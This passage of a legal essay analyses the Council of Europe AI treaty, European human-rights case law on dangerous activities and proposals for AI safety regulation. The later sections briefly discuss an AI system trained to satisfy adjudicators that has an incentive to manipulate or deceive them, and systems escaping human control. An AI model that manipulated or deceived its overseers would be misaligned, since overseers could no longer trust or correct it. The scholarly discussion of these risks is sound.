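By September 2025 the treaty had 17 signatories, according to Hoxtell's chronology. Eleven are members of the Council of Europe: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The others are Canada, the EU, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None had ratified the treaty when Stoyanova wrote in 2025, so it was not in force. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office records any later ratifications.

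Under Article 30, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the fifth ratification arrived on 5 December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

In June 2025, the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the treaty (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The EU's ratification would count towards the five needed for the treaty to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. Until it does, the treaty does not bind the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

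### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Suppose the developer of such a model were in a state that is a Party to the treaty, and the treaty were in force.

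The model would count as an AI system, and testing is one of the lifecycle activities the drafters list. Encryption protects private messages, medical records and bank accounts, so a method of breaking it could plausibly interfere with human rights. If the developer was acting on behalf of a public authority, the treaty would apply to both in the same way, subject to the exemptions. If the developer was acting on its own behalf, its duties would depend on the Party's declaration and national law. One Party might impose the full set of risk duties, while another might rely on a voluntary code.

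The research exemption is harder to apply. A model that nobody outside the testing team can use has probably not been "made available for use". But developers may let their own staff or a few partners use a model before the public can, and the treaty does not settle whether this counts as making it available, so national law would have to.

Even for a model not yet made available, the exemption fails if testers work "in such a way" that they could interfere with human rights. On a narrow reading, this concerns how they run the test. Attacking a live bank or decrypting real people's messages would lose the exemption, while studying an algorithm on an isolated computer would not. On a broad reading, the test's results matter too, and a working method of breaking common encryption is dangerous however carefully the researchers obtained it. The treaty's wording favours the narrow reading, but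 paragraph 33 of the commentary favours the broad one because it refers simply to whether testing poses a potential for interference. The commentary is not an authoritative interpretation, so a Party could defend either reading.

Article 25(2) applies even if the research exemption does. It requires Parties to exchange relevant information "as appropriate" about significant effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research. This could lead a government to warn other Parties about the weakness. However, Article 25 places this duty on governments and does not require the developer to tell its own government what it has found.

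The national security exemption could then cover part of the case. If the government asked the company to check secret government networks for the weakness, that work could be exempt even though a private company was doing it. The original commercial testing would not become exempt merely because an intelligence agency was interested in the result. The Party would initially decide which work is exempt. The treaty creates no court to correct that decision, and Parties settle disputes with each other by negotiation or other peaceful means.

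If neither exemption applies and the Party has extended the treaty's duties to companies, Article 16 would support requirements to document the finding, assess how severe and likely the harm is, reduce the risk and, where appropriate, test the model before release. The Party would also have to consider whether to ban certain uses, such as breaking other people's encryption. But the treaty does not specify which findings should delay a release or whether the developer must warn the people who maintain the vulnerable software, so the Party would have to settle both questions in its own law.

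## Can human-rights law deal with catastrophic risk?

European states already have a legal duty that could cover dangerous AI. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. The European Court of Human Rights interprets this as both a ban on killing by the state and a duty to act to protect people, including from harm by private companies. Lawyers call the duty to act a positive obligation. All 46 Council of Europe members have that duty now, whether or not they ratify the framework convention. CAHAI made the same link between safe AI and the right to life. It is harder to say how far the duty extends when the danger is very large and has never occurred.

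### The Court's tests for known dangers

The leading case, Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004), arose from a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip in April 1993, which caused a landslide that buried slum housing and killed 39 people. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to environmental case law (2025), the authorities knew or ought to have known that residents faced a real and immediate risk. The city council nevertheless opposed official advice to bring the site up to standard and refused to close it temporarily. A gas-extraction system could have worked without costing the state too much. The Court found a breach of the right to life, mainly because Turkey's regulation of the tip was defective.

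A state must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities in a way that reflects the risk to life. It must make those responsible take practical precautions, and it must tell people at risk what they face. The Court has applied this to asbestos, nuclear tests, a reservoir and the secret production of rocket fuel. The guide does not list AI as an example, but the duty extends to any activity, public or private, that may endanger life.

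Budayeva v. Russia (2008) concerned mudslides that hit a Russian town in July 2000 and killed several people. A year earlier, the responsible agency had asked for repairs to a damaged protective dam and for an early-warning system, but the authorities provided neither. The Court held that the duty to protect life also covers natural hazards that are imminent and clearly identifiable, especially recurring ones in inhabited areas. It allows states more leeway here than with industrial dangers because natural events are beyond human control. *A landslide on a mudslide?* questions whether that distinction can be maintained and proposes an "all hazards" approach instead.

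The European Court of Human Rights' 2024 climate judgment, *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, goes further. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, along with individual applicants, argued that their government was doing too little about global warming. The Court held that the right to respect for private and family life, under Article 8, includes effective protection by the state from the serious effects of climate change on life, health and quality of life. It found that Switzerland had breached this right, partly by never quantifying a national limit on its emissions.

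The Swiss government had suggested that one small country could not change the climate. The Court replied that a state can be responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that could have had "a real prospect" of altering the outcome or reducing the harm, even if nobody proves that those measures would have prevented it. Article 2 can also apply to a risk that has not yet killed the person complaining, but the risk must be "real and imminent", which the Court read as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is close enough in place and time.

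### The tests applied to an AI warning

Suppose a government's own evaluators report that a model under development in the country can break into hospital networks, and that the developer's security would not stop a capable thief. The government does nothing. Criminals steal the model's weights and use the model to shut down several hospitals, and patients die.

The families would have a strong case. The government knew of the danger, because its own evaluators had described it. It could have required better security at a reasonable cost. The families need only show that better security had a real prospect of preventing or limiting the attack, even if the government objects that the criminals would have found another way in. The state would also have to investigate the deaths and its own part in them.

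If the residents complain before any attack, their case is weaker. Article 2 can apply even when nobody has died, and the Court has recently relaxed what people must prove. In Cannavacciuolo v. Italy (2025), which concerned decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples, applicants did not have to link a particular pollutant to a particular illness. It was enough that they had lived for a long time in municipalities the state had identified as affected. With a stolen AI model, there is no comparable list of affected places, and a resident would struggle to show that she faced a greater risk than everyone else.

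The legal argument is weakest when the danger is a system escaping human control. In the cases that applicants won, officials had warnings grounded in experience, such as earlier mudslides or a hazard that existing safety rules already addressed. In the climate case, the Court relied heavily on reports by the UN's climate science panel, which no government in the case had contested. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment supported by some 30 countries. It records wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is, so a government could argue that the risk is not yet "sufficiently ascertainable".

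The climate judgment offers a good answer to that argument. The Court said that "real and imminent" must be understood in light of the grave risk that the damage will be irreversible, and a lawyer could argue the same about losing control of an AI system. But the Court was adapting its test to a process that was already killing people, and it would have to go well beyond that to cover a harm known only from theory and laboratory tests.

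For most European states the model would come from abroad, so, like Russia before the mudslide, they could prepare for the hazard but not stop it at its source. In a 2023 case about earthquakes in Türkiye, the Court listed duties to enforce building standards, inform the public and draw up crisis plans. The equivalent for AI might be secure hospital networks and a plan for running hospitals by hand. That would limit the damage from a cyberattack but do little against an AI system that no one could stop.

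### Negative rights as rules for the AI system

In all these cases the duty falls on a government. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), the computer scientist Bajgar and the legal scholar Horenovsky want AI systems themselves to respect rights. They are mainly concerned with future systems that act with little human guidance.

Their argument begins with the problem that such systems will meet situations nobody planned for. Narrow instructions are then dangerous, because a system can follow them exactly and still do harm. It needs general principles, which governments can enforce internationally only if many countries accept them. Negative rights, which protect people from interference, are a better candidate than "human values", which are too disputed. Nearly every country already protects life, bodily safety and property in some form, often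 through criminal law. Positive rights, such as a right to education, require someone to provide something, and Bajgar and Horenovsky see no reason why every AI system should have to do so.

To make rights something a machine can learn, Bajgar and Horenovsky define a behaviour as compliant if a particular system of courts or other adjudicators would judge it compliant. An AI system would learn to predict those judgments from case law, human feedback and other sources, and would use these predictions to check its plans before acting. It would block plans above a certain level of risk and discourage the rest in proportion to their risk.

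In a system that learns by maximising a numerical reward, the risk can take the form of a penalty. If R is the most the system can earn from its task, and it should never accept a chance of p or more of violating a right, they set

penalty = R / p.

If R is 100 points and p is 1 in 10,000, the penalty is a million points. A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation has an expected penalty of 1,000 points, ten times the maximum reward for the task, so the system rejects it.

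This gives catastrophe more weight than the Turing Institute's score, which stops rising at a million people. If the penalty rose in proportion to the number of deaths, a system that tolerated a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death would tolerate only a 1 in 10 billion chance of a million deaths. However, nobody could check whether the system's estimates were accurate at such low probabilities. Bajgar and Horenovsky recognise that the estimates must be well calibrated and would like formal guarantees, but have no method that provides them.

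Under the proposal, a convention would list the protected rights, national courts would enforce them against companies, and a specialised international agency could monitor AI systems and settle disputes. The suggested models are the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Adjudicators could revise a judgment if they later discovered that an AI system had deceived them.

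Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that they offer a way to frame the problem, not a finished technical solution, and that they leave out military systems. Their constraints give only limited protection against harms that arise from many systems interacting with society, because both the systems and the adjudicators may fail to predict those harms. Governments might also weaken the list of rights during negotiations, as they did with the protections in the framework convention.

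The most serious difficulty is that a system trained to satisfy adjudicators has an incentive to manipulate them. Bajgar and Horenovsky call this one of the main open challenges, and reply that most other approaches to AI safety share it. That is a fair defence of human rights against rival sets of values, but it does not solve the control problem. Rights can define what a system must not do, but engineers still have to make it obey. The constraint also would not help much once a thief had copied the weights and trained it away.

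### Harm without an identifiable victim

Critics who find the human-rights frame too narrow object that courts look for a person whose rights someone has violated, ask for evidence of the cause, and offer a remedy afterwards. An unprecedented catastrophe may have no earlier cases to learn from, and an irreversible one may be impossible to remedy. In the climate case, the European Court of Human Rights itself described its judicial function as "by definition reactive rather than proactive".

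Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, developed part of this criticism in *Beyond the Individual* (2021). She distinguishes harm to individuals and to groups from societal harm, which damages an interest that everyone shares, such as democracy or the rule of law. Each person's loss may be too small or too hard to prove for a lawsuit, even when society loses a great deal. CAHAI had noticed the same gap in 2020. Drawing on environmental law, Smuha proposes mandatory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring, and a right to go to court without showing individual harm. These measures would suit runaway AI better than a claim for damages would, though runaway AI was not her main concern.

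In *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2021), Smuha defends human rights as a foundation against the charges that they are too individualistic and too narrow. She argues that they need more specific legislation and stronger enforcement. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite her to support the claim that existing human-rights structures must change before they can serve AI safety.

The climate judgment shows that courts can make some of these changes themselves. The individual women lost because they did not meet the Court's "especially high" threshold, which required intense personal exposure and a pressing need for individual protection. But the Court let the association sue on its members' behalf without showing that any of them met that threshold. A properly constituted group representing people at risk from AI could ask for the same treatment.

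A case about AI catastrophe might not get the same concession. The Court tied it to the special features of climate change, including its effects on future generations, and still refuses complaints brought simply in the public interest. It also noted that no article of the Convention is designed to protect the environment as such, and that other treaties and national laws are better suited to doing so. One could say much the same about AI catastrophe, and some safety researchers have drafted a treaty to address it.

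### A separate safety treaty

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the computing power used to train AI, track the specialised chips this requires, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the governments would not trust one another, much of the proposal is about verification.

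Such a treaty would address the criticism about timing, since it would apply before training began and would not require a victim. It would also cover China, which had no part in negotiating the framework convention. Its weakness is that governments would have to accept a halt, and give up commercial and military advantages, because of a danger whose likelihood is disputed. The United States was unwilling to accept binding rules for private companies even in the much milder framework convention.

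Human-rights law would still have a role alongside a separate treaty. Inspections of data centres and bans on research would affect privacy, property and free expression. European governments would have to justify those restrictions in court, and the right to life would be one of their better arguments.

### Present abuses and distant risks

The philosopher Mathias Risse asked human-rights scholars to think about superior machines well before most governments did. His *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that human rights rest on the idea that human life is inviolable, and on an unstated assumption that humans rank above other forms of life. Machines that were sentient, more intelligent than people and perhaps morally better would call that assumption into question. Risse accepted that this might never happen but thought it urgent to put the subject on the agenda, alongside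 the threats that technology already poses to human rights. His question differs partly from the safety researcher's, because a superintelligent system could be harmless and still cast doubt on the reasons we give for human rights.

Others think this kind of attention has a downside. In March 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors criticised an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that its focus on hypothetical future risks ignored harms already happening, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. On this view, talk of superintelligence also helps the companies, because it makes their products look powerful and distracts regulators from what the companies are doing today.

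There is some evidence against the claim about distraction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. However, the experiments measured public opinion, not how ministries allocate their limited staff. If a committee as small as CAHAI had spent meetings on superintelligence, it would have had less time for discrimination or surveillance. The two agendas compete less where one measure serves both, such as giving auditors independent access to AI systems.

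Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about loss of control for years, supports the framework convention. In *Endorse the AI Treaty!*, a campaign page of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), he welcomes the treaty as "a ground level of agreement" on managing what he expects to become the dominant technology. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) also lists him as a supporter. Rotenberg founded the center and took part in both CAHAI and CAI.

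Russell signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so his endorsement is evidence that someone can take catastrophic risk seriously and still want a human-rights treaty. But the endorsement does not mention that risk, so it does not show that he thinks the treaty deals with it. His phrase "ground level" suggests a minimum to build on. In CAIDP's *Council of Europe Unveils First Global AI Treaty, Garnering Initial Signatories*, the organisation's president, Merve Hickok, said the campaign's organisers had not achieved every outcome they thought necessary.

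### Where the positions divide

Much of the disagreement comes down to four practical questions.

| Approach | Whose harm counts | When the law acts | Proof needed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to life | People within a state's jurisdiction | Once the state knows, or should know, of the danger | A serious and ascertainable threat | States |
| Negative rights for AI | Anyone the system might injure | Before the system acts | A prediction of how adjudicators would rule | Developers and operators, through national law |
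| Smuha's societal measures | Society as well as individuals | Before and during use | No individual victim required | Whoever the legislation names |
| Separate safety treaty | Everyone | Before training | Computing power or type of research | States that join, and developers under their control |

The standard of proof is the hardest of these issues to settle, because each side fears a different mistake. If courts demand solid evidence of an unprecedented danger, they may get it only after the harm has happened. If they accept a plausible theory, a government could use one to justify censorship or shut down research it dislikes. Human-rights lawyers have good reason to worry about the second mistake, since governments have often restricted rights in the name of security.

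It is clearer whom the law binds, but the answer is discouraging for anyone relying on the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In 2024 the Court ruled on an application by six young people in Portugal who tried to hold 32 other European states responsible for the effects of their emissions. According to the Court's guide, the judges accepted that climate change is "truly existential" for humankind but refused to extend those states' duties to people living in Portugal. They left open whether the same applies to more localised harm across borders. The United States is not a party to the European Convention, so if a model from California harmed someone in Lisbon, she could complain in Strasbourg only that Portugal had failed to protect her.
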